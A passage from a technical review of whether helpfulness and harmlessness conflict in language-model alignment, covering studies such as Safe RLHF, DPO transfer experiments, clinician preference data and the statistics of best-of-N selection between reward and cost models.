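Reward Soup beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which suggests that one goal need not come at the expense of the other. When GPT-4o did the scoring, Reward Soup was ahead on both goals for Mistral-7B and the smaller Llama model. Preference Vector's results look more like a trade-off, since it was more helpful than Safe RLHF on all three models but less harmless on two. Reward Soup's results are more persuasive because Liang and colleagues had an interest in Preference Vector's success but not in Reward Soup's. Safe RLHF did especially badly on Mistral-7B, where it was the least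 helpful method in the study.

If one training method does worse than another on both helpfulness and harmlessness, there is still room to improve on one without doing worse on the other. Some of the apparent conflict between the two goals in training therefore comes from the training method.

### The case for a conflict on some prompts only

Bai and colleagues themselves supplied some of the evidence for this view. They trained a preference model on a mixture of both kinds of comparison, and it learned to favor helpful responses to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. If helpfulness and harmlessness had opposed each other on every prompt, mixing the data would have produced a model that did poorly on both.

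*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. This works poorly for dual-use requests, such as questions about biology or computer security that a student and an attacker might phrase the same way. Safe-completion training instead focuses on the response, rewarding the model for being as helpful as it can within a safety policy. The model may answer in general terms, leave out dangerous details or suggest a safer alternative.

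OpenAI reported that the method made its models both more helpful and safer, with the clearest safety gains on dual-use prompts, and that the remaining unsafe responses were less severe. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, and the results are averages over many prompts. Still, they fit the idea that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict less when a model learns to write a kind of response it rarely produced before.

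### Opposed, unrelated or aligned

Bhandari and colleagues tested how training on one goal affects another in several datasets. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one goal with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Then, for each pair labelled for the other goal, they checked whether training had made the model favor the preferred response more strongly relative to the rejected one. If training has no systematic effect, this happens in 50 percent of pairs.

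| Dataset | Goal in training | Goal in the test | Share of pairs improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 38.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 41.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 51.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honesty | 84.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Following instructions | 85.8% |

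In HH-RLHF, the public version of Bai and colleagues' data, the two goals are opposed. Training a much newer language model on either goal made it worse on the other, the same pattern that Bai and colleagues found in their preference models. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training left helpfulness almost unchanged. The result of 51.4 percent is within one standard error (about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 test pairs) of the 50 percent expected if the goals were unrelated. Helpfulness training, however, improved harmlessness considerably. The two goals in UltraFeedback reward many of the same qualities and are clearly aligned.

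If reward and cost are unrelated, a helpful response is no more likely to be harmful than any other, and a large pool will probably contain some responses that do well on both. Such responses are rarer if higher reward tends to come with higher cost. Published claims of a "tension" between helpfulness and harmlessness often don't distinguish between these cases.

The results for PKU-SafeRLHF also depend on the direction of transfer, whereas the correlation between reward and cost is symmetric. Transfer between goals depends on how training changes the model, so the percentages in the table can't be converted into values of ρ. One likely cause of the asymmetry is that the harmlessness pairs often contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe response. A model can learn to tell these apart without learning which answer is more informative.

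Bhandari and colleagues then trained the same models on the other goal. On HH-RLHF, a model trained on harmlessness first and helpfulness second scored 61.4 percent on harmlessness and 57.8 percent on helpfulness. A model trained in the opposite order scored 59.7 and 55.4 percent. All four scores were above 50 percent but below the 66 or 67 percent reached by training on one goal alone. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness stayed at 95.9 percent after helpfulness training, but helpfulness fell from 67.3 to 57.4 percent after harmlessness training. So safety training can reduce helpfulness even on a dataset where helpfulness training improves safety.

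Bhandari and colleagues also looked for conflict in the training updates. A gradient is the direction in which training would change the model's parameters, and if two goals directly oppose each other, their gradients should point in opposite directions. The cosine between the gradients, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, was between −0.007 and 0.028 in every experiment. They conclude that direct opposition between gradients is probably not the main cause of the losses. However, the cosine was also near zero on UltraFeedback, where the goals clearly helped each other, so a near-zero cosine is weak evidence about whether the goals in a dataset are opposed or aligned.

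The content of the pairs also matters, and researchers describe it differently. Bhandari and colleagues write that the more helpful responses in their PKU-SafeRLHF data were predominantly benign, which would explain why helpfulness training improved harmlessness. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini label responses from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF as safe or unsafe. They report that 82.2 percent of the PKU-SafeRLHF responses that annotators had preferred as safer were unsafe, which is possible because annotators only chose the safer of two. In HH-RLHF, 87.2 percent of the rejected responses were safe. The two descriptions of PKU-SafeRLHF are hard to reconcile, although the studies used different labels and probably different subsets. If many pairs contain two unsafe responses, a model can learn to prefer the safer one without learning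 to give safe answers.

### How often the labels favor different responses

PKU-SafeRLHF could provide more direct evidence, because annotators labelled the same pairs for both goals. Let q be the share of concordant pairs, in which the more helpful response is also the more harmful one. If there are no ties and each pair is a random draw from one pool, the expected value of τ is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

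A conflict rate of 30 percent would correspond to a τ of −0.40, 50 percent to 0, and 70 percent to 0.40. When the rate is below 50 percent, the goals agree more often than they conflict, even if there are many conflicts.

Ji and colleagues don't appear to report q, but they give two examples, both harmful requests. In one, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Response A suggests an intermediary, and response B warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. Annotators judged B both more helpful and less harmful. In the other, a user asks how to hack into a government database, and both responses describe methods of attack. Annotators judged one response more helpful and the other less harmful. In these examples, the labels conflict when both responses comply and agree when one refuses, the reverse of what the serial-killer example would suggest.

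The annotation rules help explain how this can happen. Under these rules, helpfulness depends first on accuracy, then on how much relevant information the response gives and how well it follows instructions. According to the rules, safety often conflicts with these qualities, especially when the request is unsafe, such as one for bomb-making instructions. But a refusal can also be informative. When a user asks how to injure someone with sulfuric acid, a refusal that explains the danger and recommends medical care after contact is rated more helpful than a bare apology.

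Anyone with the public dataset could calculate q, but the result would not describe an ordinary pool of responses. Ji and colleagues generated one response and then ten more to the same prompt, kept the three least similar to the first, removed any garbled ones, and paired the first with a random one of the rest. These pairs may contrast a refusal with an answer more often than random pairs do. The responses also came from Alpaca models, which comply with harmful requests far more often than most current assistants do.

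### Clinicians' preferences and safety ratings

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from medicine, where harm usually comes from mistakes rather than the user's intentions. More than 736 clinicians from at least 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons of responses to medical questions from 13 language models. In each comparison, they chose the better of two responses without knowing which models had written them. They also rated responses from −2 to 2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, with negative ratings for clinically significant failures.

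Elhassan and colleagues checked each clinician's choice against the same clinician's ratings in 5,168 comparisons with complete data. The safety contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response had a lower rating than the rejected one. The safety non-informativeness rate also counts comparisons in which the two ratings were tied.

| Criterion | Chosen response rated lower | Ratings equal | Chosen response rated higher |
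|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

The published non-informativeness rate for harmlessness is 46.0 percent, the sum of the first two columns. In 19.8 percent of comparisons, the chosen response had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria.

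Clinicians chose the safer response in 54 of the 58 pairs (93 percent) where the harmlessness ratings differed, although Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. The figure would be about 50 percent if preference and safety were unrelated, and lower if they were opposed. Taking preference as the reward order and a low harmlessness rating as high cost gives a τ-b of (4 − 54)/√(100 × 58), or −0.66.

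The ties do not necessarily indicate danger either. With only five possible ratings, two good responses will often receive the same rating, and a clinician can then choose the clearer one without giving up any safety. When two unsafe responses tie, neither is a safe choice, but the non-informativeness rate counts both kinds of tie.

The agreement in this study probably looks stronger than a reward–cost correlation would, for three reasons. Clinicians chose the better response overall, and most would count safety as part of that, whereas annotators for *BeaverTails* ranked helpfulness without regard to harm. The same clinician also made the choice and gave the ratings, so a good general impression of a response could influence both. Finally, the two responses often came from different models, and such responses can differ more in quality than two samples from one model.

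Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the clinicians' choices. Differences in accuracy and harmlessness gave a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit from 0 to 1) of 0.551, differences in length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588, and all the features together gave 0.731. The two groups of features overlap heavily, since 0.551 and 0.588 add up to far more than 0.731. Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but an incomplete medical answer may leave out a warning the patient needs.

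Their concern about safety is better founded when responses are judged against absolute standards. Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS-120B most, yet 18.0 percent of its harmlessness ratings were failures, compared with 7.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second. Preferred responses also tended to be longer, and long responses failed on harmlessness about twice as often as short ones (49.7 against 22.6 percent). But both comparisons combine different prompts, so they can be distorted in the same way as a pooled correlation. The models answered different sets of questions, and long responses may have gone to harder cases.

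### The expected sign of ρ by type of prompt

Together, these studies suggest that ρ varies across prompts and pools. The table lists predictions, not measurements, for a reward model that scores helpfulness without penalizing harm.

| Type of prompt | Responses in the pool | Expected ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Answers | Near zero, or negative where mistakes can cause harm |
| Borderline | Full answers and refusals | Positive |
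| Borderline | Full answers and safe partial answers | Positive, zero or negative |
| Plainly harmful | Answers and refusals | Strongly positive |
| Plainly harmful | Answers only | Positive |
| Plainly harmful | Refusals only | Near zero or negative |

For a benign prompt such as a request for a bread recipe, all the responses are about equally safe, so the differences in cost are mostly noise and the measured ρ will be close to zero whatever the reward scores are. For medical questions, ρ should be negative because a wrong dose is both unhelpful and dangerous. If some responses add unnecessary warnings, however, the cost model may score them as slightly safer and the reward model as slightly less helpful, which would make ρ weakly positive. This effect is probably the best argument that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on benign prompts.

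For borderline prompts, whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict depends mostly on which responses are in the pool. Suppose a pool has four refusals and four full answers, and every refusal has a lower reward and a lower cost than every full answer. If the scores are otherwise unrelated, the expected ρ is 0.76, by the formula for mixed pools. For the same prompt, the pool could instead have four partial answers that leave out the dangerous details, along with the four full answers. The partial answers still have lower costs, but if they are as helpful as the full answers on average, with rewards spread over the same range, the expected ρ is zero. If users need only the safe part and the reward model scores every partial answer above every full one, the expected ρ is −0.76.

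Plainly harmful prompts give the strongest reason to expect a positive ρ. More complete instructions for making a weapon are more useful to the person who asked and more dangerous. But if a model always refuses, its pools contain only better and worse refusals. An explanation or a referral to professional help can make a refusal more helpful and perhaps slightly safer. The result also depends on how annotators understand helpfulness. In the bribery example, they judged the refusal both more helpful and less harmful. A reward model trained on many such judgements could produce a negative ρ even in a pool that mixes refusals with compliant answers.

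The evidence therefore better supports the view that the conflict depends on the prompt than the view that it is general. But most of this evidence comes from training results, selected pairs or overall preferences, and none of it directly measures ρ in pools of responses from one model.

### A measurement that would separate the views

The missing experiment would compare ρ across types of prompt, using pools of responses from current models. Researchers would first sort prompts into benign, borderline and plainly harmful ones without looking at any responses. Sorting them afterwards would be circular, because a prompt might be put in the harmful group because its helpful responses had high cost scores. They would then sample 20 responses to each prompt from at least two models, one trained mainly to refuse and one trained to give safe partial answers. They would report the distribution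 of ρ for each type of prompt, first over all responses and then without the refusals.

If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in general, the average ρ should be positive for all three types of prompt, even without the refusals. If the conflict depends on the prompt, ρ should be clearly positive on harmful prompts that receive both answers and refusals, and near zero or negative on benign ones. On borderline prompts, the model that gives partial answers should have a lower ρ than the model that refuses.

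The experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose the true ρ varies between prompts of the same type with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 300 prompts of each type and pools of 20, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.02 for each type and 0.03 for the difference between two types, so a difference of 0.1 would be easy to detect.

The scoring models are a greater difficulty because they may order a current assistant's responses poorly, especially when nearly all of the responses are safe. Dai and colleagues trained these models on responses from Alpaca-7B and its successors. Annotators should therefore judge a random sample of pairs from the same pools, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If q is the share of pairs in which the more helpful response is also the more harmful one, then 2q − 1 gives a second estimate of the correlation that doesn't depend on either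 scoring model.

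## What a given correlation implies for trade-offs and for agreement at the top

Suppose researchers measure a ρ of 0.3 on some type of prompt. To work out what this means for the one response a user receives, they need a model of how reward and cost vary together. The simplest model assumes that the N responses in a pool are independent draws, and that reward and cost are jointly normal within a prompt. Each score then follows a bell curve, and average cost changes linearly with reward.

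Responses sampled repeatedly from one language model are independent. Joint normality of their scores is only an approximation, most plausible when all the responses are of one kind, such as full answers. It is least plausible when a pool mixes answers with refusals, because the scores then form two clusters.

In the formulas below, ρ is the Pearson correlation. In the normal model, Spearman's coefficient is (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), which is always within 0.02 of ρ, but the gap can be large with other distributions. Expected cost depends on the actual scores, while which response comes top depends only on their order, so results about the top response also hold for scores that become jointly normal after an increasing transformation of one or both scales.

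### The expected cost of the reward-best response

In statistics, if you sort pairs of values by X, the Y paired with the largest X is the *concomitant* of the maximum (*On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants*, 2023). The cost of the reward-best response is a concomitant, with reward as X and cost as Y.

In the normal model, the cost of any response is

cost = mean cost + ρ × (standard deviation of cost) × (standardised reward) + residual.

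Standardised reward is the number of standard deviations by which a response's reward exceeds the mean for the prompt. The residual is the part of cost that has nothing to do with reward, and it averages zero. Picking the highest reward favors a high standardised reward, but it doesn't favor any particular residual, so the residual of the reward-best response also averages zero. Therefore

expected cost of the reward-best response = mean cost + ρ × (standard deviation of cost) × m(N),

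where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, credits this result to David and Galambos and uses it to speed up searches of large databases.

The expected maximum has no simple closed form. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral, which for the maximum is

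m(N) = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer the shortcut (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, which gives 1.77 at N = 16 and 2.34 at N = 64. The better-known √(2 ln N) is only an upper bound, and at N = 16 it is a third too high.

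The table shows how far selection by reward moves the expected cost, in standard deviations of cost.

| N | m(N) | ρ = −0.3 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.029 | −0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.766 | −0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 2.344 | −0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.41 |

Suppose the responses to a prompt have a mean cost of −2.56 and a standard deviation of 2, so that 10 percent of them have a cost above zero and are unsafe. If ρ is 0.6, the expected cost of the reward-best response is −0.44 with 16 samples but rises to 0.25, which is in the unsafe range, with 64.

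These are averages, and single pools vary a lot around them. Pham gives the variance of a concomitant, which implies that at ρ = 0.6 and N = 16, the cost of the reward-best response has a standard deviation 0.86 times that of an ordinary response. Selecting by reward raises the whole distribution of cost but narrows it only slightly.

Landesberg's data on judges allow a rough check of the formula. If a judge's grades and the reference scores are jointly normal with correlation r, the judge's choice exceeds the mean quality by r × m(N) standard deviations, and the best response exceeds it by m(N). Recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves, should then equal r for every pool size. Landesberg reports both numbers for five judges and pools of four:

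| Judge | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The prediction was within 6 percentage points for every judge, even though the grades had many ties and were not normally distributed. It failed badly only in the small pilot with fresh samples from one model, where recovery was close to zero.

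### What zero correlation means

A safety team will usually care more about how often the returned response is unsafe than about its average cost. Suppose again that each response has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe. The normal model then gives these chances that the reward-best response is unsafe:

| N | ρ = −0.3 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 10% | 16% | 23% |
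| 16 | 3% | 10% | 22% | 40% |
| 64 | 2% | 10% | 27% | 56% |

In the column for zero correlation, the risk is 10 percent whether the system draws 1, 4 or 64 samples. Zero correlation makes the two scores independent in the normal model, so picking the response with the highest reward is no safer or riskier than picking one at random.

If the reward and cost scores are independent, optimising for helpfulness doesn't make a system more harmful, although developers sometimes worry that it must. They can increase N from 1 to 64 and gain 2.34 standard deviations of reward with no expected loss of safety.

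However, extra samples don't make the system any safer either, even though a safe response is practically always available. The chance that all 16 responses are unsafe is 0.1¹⁶, but selection by reward still picks an unsafe one in one pool out of ten. If the system discarded unsafe responses first and then chose by reward, the expected reward at N = 16 would fall by only about 0.05 standard deviations. In nine pools out of ten, the highest-reward response is already safe, so nothing changes. In the remaining pools, the reward of the best safe response is on average half a standard deviation lower.

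Zero correlation therefore means that reward and cost do not trade off on average, but also that selecting by reward does not protect against high cost. Selecting by reward would be enough to keep cost low only if ρ were strongly negative, although people may take "uncorrelated" to mean that it is enough.

A *mean* ρ of zero across prompts is more worrying than a ρ of zero on every prompt. If ρ is 0.6 on half the prompts and −0.6 on the other half, with 10 percent of responses unsafe on each, the risk at N = 16 is about 40 percent on the first half and well under 1 percent on the second. The overall risk is 20 percent, twice the 10 percent that the mean would suggest. The increase on the first half outweighs the decrease on the second because risk can't fall below zero. Noise in the cost scores also makes a positive correlation look less dangerous than it is, because it pulls the measured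 ρ towards zero.

When the normal model fails, zero correlation also does not guarantee independence. For example, the safest responses might have middling rewards, with more harmful ones at both extremes. ρ could then be zero even though the response with the highest reward was unsafe more often than a random one.

### How many responses are worth considering

A response is undominated if no other response in the pool is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Any sensible rule for combining reward and cost will pick an undominated response, so the number of undominated responses is one measure of how much choice a pool offers.

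Under independence, the expected number has a short derivation. List the responses from the highest reward to the lowest. The first is always undominated. The second is undominated only if its cost is lower than the first one's, which has a probability of 1/2. In general, the k-th response is undominated only if it has the lowest cost of the first k, and because the costs are in random order, the probability is 1/k. Adding these up gives

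expected number of undominated responses = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

The Pareto-optimal responses always include the reward-best response and the lowest-cost response. Any others have less reward than the reward-best response and a higher cost than the lowest-cost one, but no other response in the pool has both more reward and a lower cost than they do.

| | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
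| Expected number of undominated responses | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Expected number of compromises | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pools with no compromise | 71% | 27% | 9% |

In a pool of four independent responses, the system can usually choose only between the response with the best reward score and the one with the best cost score. A pool of 16 usually also contains one or two compromises between them. The expected number of undominated responses grows like the natural logarithm of the pool size N, so each doubling of the pool adds only about 0.7.

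A system that subtracts λ times the cost from the reward cannot select every possible compromise between the two. For points spread evenly over a square, *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) proves that for large N a weighted sum can select only between 1/2 and 5/6 of the undominated points on average, whatever the weights. In simulations the share was close to 0.7. A weighted sum misses a point that lies in a dent between two others, because one of its neighbours always has a higher total. The exact share would differ for normally distributed scores, because weighted sums depend on the distances between scores as well as their order.

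The number of undominated responses increases with ρ, from 1 at ρ = −1, where the most helpful response is also the safest and dominates all the others, to N at ρ = 1, where every gain in helpfulness brings more harm and no response dominates any other. For correlations in between, *The Pareto Secretary Problem* (Cristi, Kong and Zhang, 2026) proves that with two jointly normal scores the expected number approaches a × ln N in large samples, where a depends on the correlation. The paper studies a harder problem than best-of-N, in which candidates arrive one at a time and a decision-maker must accept or reject each on the spot, aiming to choose an undominated one. In that problem, the expected number of undominated candidates determines how often the best strategy fails.

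For reward and cost, the coefficient works out at

a = 1 + ρ × arccos(−ρ) / √(1 − ρ²),

with the angle in radians. This is 1 under independence. The growth is logarithmic for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, and the correlation only makes it faster or slower. In pools of ordinary size, a is a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect and won't give an exact count.

Researchers in optimisation have found the same pattern in problems with far more candidates. *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012) studied artificial search problems with two, three or five goals, and found that correlation between the goals changed the number of undominated solutions by several orders of magnitude. When goals conflicted, there were sometimes too many to list. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) also reports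 fewer undominated solutions as correlation rises. In both papers, higher is better for every goal, so a negative correlation there corresponds to a positive ρ between reward and cost.

As ρ rises, more responses are undominated, but the compromises between reward and cost get worse. Suppose a system standardises both scores and picks the response with the highest reward minus cost. That difference has a variance of 2 − 2ρ and a correlation of √((1 − ρ)/2) with reward. By the concomitant formula, the system therefore achieves a fraction equal to this correlation of the reward gain available from choosing by reward alone. By symmetry, it achieves the same fraction of the greatest possible reduction in cost.

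| | ρ = −0.3 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient a | 0.60 | 1 | 1.59 | 2.66 |
| Share of each maximum gain from equal weights | 81% | 71% | 59% | 45% |

At N = 16 and ρ = 0, weighting reward and cost equally improves each by 1.25 standard deviations, while choosing by reward alone improves reward by 1.77 and leaves cost unchanged. At ρ = 0.6, equal weights improve each by only 0.79, even though the pool contains more undominated responses. A large undominated set can therefore result from conflict between the two scores, so anyone reporting its size should also report how good its members are on each score.

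### How often the two winners are the same response

If reward and cost are independent, the response with the highest reward also has the lowest cost with probability 1/N, because each of the N responses is equally likely to have the lowest cost whichever one has the highest reward. The probability is 25 percent for a pool of 4, 6.3 percent for 16 and 1.6 percent for 64. It also follows from a result in *Records for Some Stationary Dependent Sequences* (2018) that, with two independent scores, a particular item is the best of N on both with probability 1/N². Adding this probability over all N items gives 1/N.

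For a pool of two there is also an exact formula when the scores are correlated. The winners are the same if the response with more reward has less cost, so the differences in reward and cost must have opposite signs. For jointly normal scores, this has a probability of

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The result is 0.60 for ρ = −0.3, 0.50 for ρ = 0, 0.40 for ρ = 0.3 and 0.30 for ρ = 0.6. It is also the expected share of discordant pairs, (1 − τ)/2.

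Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, give a formula for any N. They wanted to know whether the wettest day at one weather station is also the wettest day at another, which is the same question with days in place of responses. Let F be the probability that a given response beats a fresh one on both scores. To win both contests, the response has to beat all N − 1 others on both, and any of the N responses can do so. The agreement probability is therefore

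N × average of F^(N−1),

where the average is over all the responses that the model might produce.

In the normal model, this average has to be computed numerically. Gwern simulated it in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* for two scores where higher is better on both. His result for N = 2 implies a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to a reward–cost ρ of −0.25.

| N | Agreement at ρ = −0.25 | Agreement under independence |
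|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 34.5% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 21.1% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 11.1% | 5.0% |

The judge in Landesberg's main experiment had a similar correlation, 0.27, and a top-1 accuracy of 31.6 percent, slightly below the simulated 34.5 percent for pools of four.

Agreement continues to fall as N grows, and in the normal model it tends to zero unless ρ is exactly −1. This follows from a theorem by Sibuya (1960), in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*. *Multivariate extreme value theory* (2024) states the theorem in terms of a threshold. If the correlation between two scores is below 1, then among the items that exceed the threshold on the first score, the share that also exceed it on the second goes to zero as the threshold rises.

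The concomitant formula helps explain why. Suppose ρ is −0.8, so helpfulness and harmlessness are strongly aligned. In a pool of 16, the reward-best response is on average 0.8 × 1.77 = 1.41 standard deviations below the mean cost, while the lowest-cost response is 1.77 below it, a gap of 0.35. With a million responses, the expected maximum is 4.87 and the gap is 0.97. Only the residual could close the gap, and its standard deviation is 0.6 at any N. As N grows, the gap widens, so the reward-best response needs an increasingly unlikely residual to also have the lowest cost.

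The decline is slower than 1/N when the scores are aligned. By the rate in *On extremes for Gaussian subordination* (2025), agreement should fall roughly like

N^(−(1 − r)/(1 + r)) × (ln N)^(−r/(1 + r)), with r = −ρ.

For r = 0.25, this predicts that agreement in a pool of 16 is 0.38 times the agreement in a pool of 4, the same ratio as in Gwern's simulated values. Gwern writes that the probability "approaches 1/n", which is too pessimistic, because the simulated agreement is 1.4 times the 1/N expected from independent scores at N = 4, 2.1 times at N = 16 and 2.2 times at N = 20. Agreement therefore grows relative to chance even as it falls toward zero. If ρ is positive, agreement falls faster than 1/N, and at ρ = 0.6 it is well below 1 percent in a pool of 16.

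Gwern also calculated the correlation needed for a single response to be best on both scores half the time. It is a ρ of about −0.58 for a pool of 4, −0.83 for 16, −0.90 for 64 and −0.92 for 193. To keep agreement constant, the correlation must get closer to perfect as the pool grows. *Maxima of a triangular array of multivariate Gaussian sequence* (2014) describes Hüsler and Reiss's general version of this result, in which the two maxima stay dependent in large samples only if the correlation approaches 1 at a certain rate. Scores that are not jointly normal, and whose extremes tend to occur together, can keep agreeing at a fixed rate however large the pool becomes.

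Disagreement about the best response is poor evidence of a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. At a ρ of −0.8 between reward and cost, the two goals mostly go together, yet in a pool of 16 the highest-reward response and the lowest-cost response differ more often than not. Gwern makes the same point about people, noting that the tallest basketball player isn't the best one, although height clearly helps.

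### Harmless and consequential disagreement

The reward-best response can have a satisfactory cost without having the lowest in the pool. At ρ = −0.8, it achieves 80 percent of the greatest possible reduction in cost for any N, even though its chance of having the lowest cost shrinks towards zero as N grows. Gwern criticises selection procedures that credit a candidate only for being top on several traits, because a candidate with high values on all of them may be top on none. A safety evaluation based only on argmax disagreement has this flaw, since it treats a cost of −5.9 as a failure if another response scored −6.0.

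Disagreement matters when the reward-best response is unsafe and the system could have avoided it cheaply. Two rates separate this from the harmless kind:

- The harmless disagreement rate is the share of prompts on which the reward-best and lowest-cost responses differ, but the reward-best response has a cost of zero or below.
- The consequential disagreement rate at margin δ is the share of prompts on which the reward-best response has a cost above zero, and at least one response with a cost of zero or below has a reward no more than δ lower.

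The Bradley–Terry model helps in choosing the margin. A lead of 0.4 reward points means a judge would prefer the first response about 60 percent of the time. Many developers would give up that lead for a safe answer. In the pool of responses about cleaning products, the unsafe response C has a reward of 2.6 and the safe response B has 2.1, so judges should prefer C 62 percent of the time. The disagreement is consequential with a margin of 0.5 and not with a margin of 0.4, so reporting the rate at several margins is better than defending one.

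Some prompts fall outside both rates. The reward-best response may be unsafe, with no safe response scoring nearly as high on reward, so avoiding it noticeably reduces helpfulness. In very small pools, every response may be unsafe.

The next table gives the normal model's predictions for pools of 16, with a 10 percent chance that any response is unsafe and a margin of half a standard deviation of reward. If rewards within a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.8, that margin is 0.4 points.

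| Outcome | ρ = −0.25 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same response wins on both scores | 13% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Harmless disagreement | 83% | 84% | 60% |
| Consequential disagreement | 3% | 6% | 17% |
| Reward-best response unsafe, no safe response within the margin | 1% | 4% | 23% |

The two winners differ on at least 87 percent of prompts in every column, so the overall disagreement rate barely distinguishes mild alignment from serious conflict. The rate of consequential disagreement is about six times as high at ρ = 0.6 as at ρ = −0.25. When the scores are independent, the winners differ on 94 percent of prompts, but a safety filter could fix the disagreement with little loss of reward on only 6 percent.

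Both rates use the cost model's scores to classify responses as safe or unsafe. If the model gives a dangerous response a cost below zero, the disagreement counts as harmless. People could estimate how often this happens by checking a sample of the responses scored below zero.

The last row of the table grows even faster than the consequential rate. At ρ = 0.6, responses with high rewards are often unsafe, so the runners-up that a filter would fall back on tend to be unsafe too. Larger pools help somewhat. With independent scores, when the reward-best response is unsafe, increasing N from 16 to 64 raises the chance of finding a safe response within the margin from 59 to 69 percent. On prompts with a strongly positive ρ, a language model that writes safer helpful answers would probably help more than a better rule for choosing among the current model's answers.

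## How often scoring models pick different responses

Two scoring models can pick different responses from the same pool because one is wrong or because they measure different things. If two reward models both score helpfulness and pick different responses, at least one has made an error. A reward model and a cost model can disagree even if both are perfect, since the most helpful response may not be the least harmful. Real reward and cost models probably disagree for both reasons. Averaging several reward models can cancel out some of their errors, but combining a reward score with a cost score only sets how much more harm to accept for a given gain in helpfulness.

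Most published measurements compare models that are supposed to measure the same thing. They are still useful here because they indicate how much disagreement can come from error alone.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured disagreement that could only come from error. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times on the same human comparisons with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per size. These models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 71.4 percent on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2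 percent on an assistant's replies, with standard deviations below 1 point.

These models would score about the same on an accuracy test. Accuracy predicts the average quality of a model's picks from a pool of 16 responses, with a correlation of 0.87 in *RewardBench 2*, but two equally accurate models can pick different responses. The next table shows how often the largest T5 models picked the same one. A smaller T5 model wrote the summaries, and a small version of PaLM 2 wrote the replies.

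| N | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, same pretraining | Replies, different pretraining | Replies, same pretraining | Chance (1/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.1% | 85.9% | 81.2% | 86.0% | 50% |
| 4 | 61.8% | 74.3% | 66.6% | 74.6% | 25% |
| 8 | 50.3% | 65.5% | 53.6% | 63.5% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 40.0% | 56.7% | 43.6% | 54.7% | 6.3% |
| 32 | 32.3% | 49.7% | 34.5% | 46.6% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 26.2% | 43.3% | not tested | not tested | 1.6% |

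In pools of 16 responses, two scoring models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses 56 to 60 percent of the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often but were no more accurate, so the extra agreement probably came from shared mistakes. In pools of four, two models, with or without the same pretraining, agreed roughly twice as often as Landesberg's main judge agreed with its reference scores.

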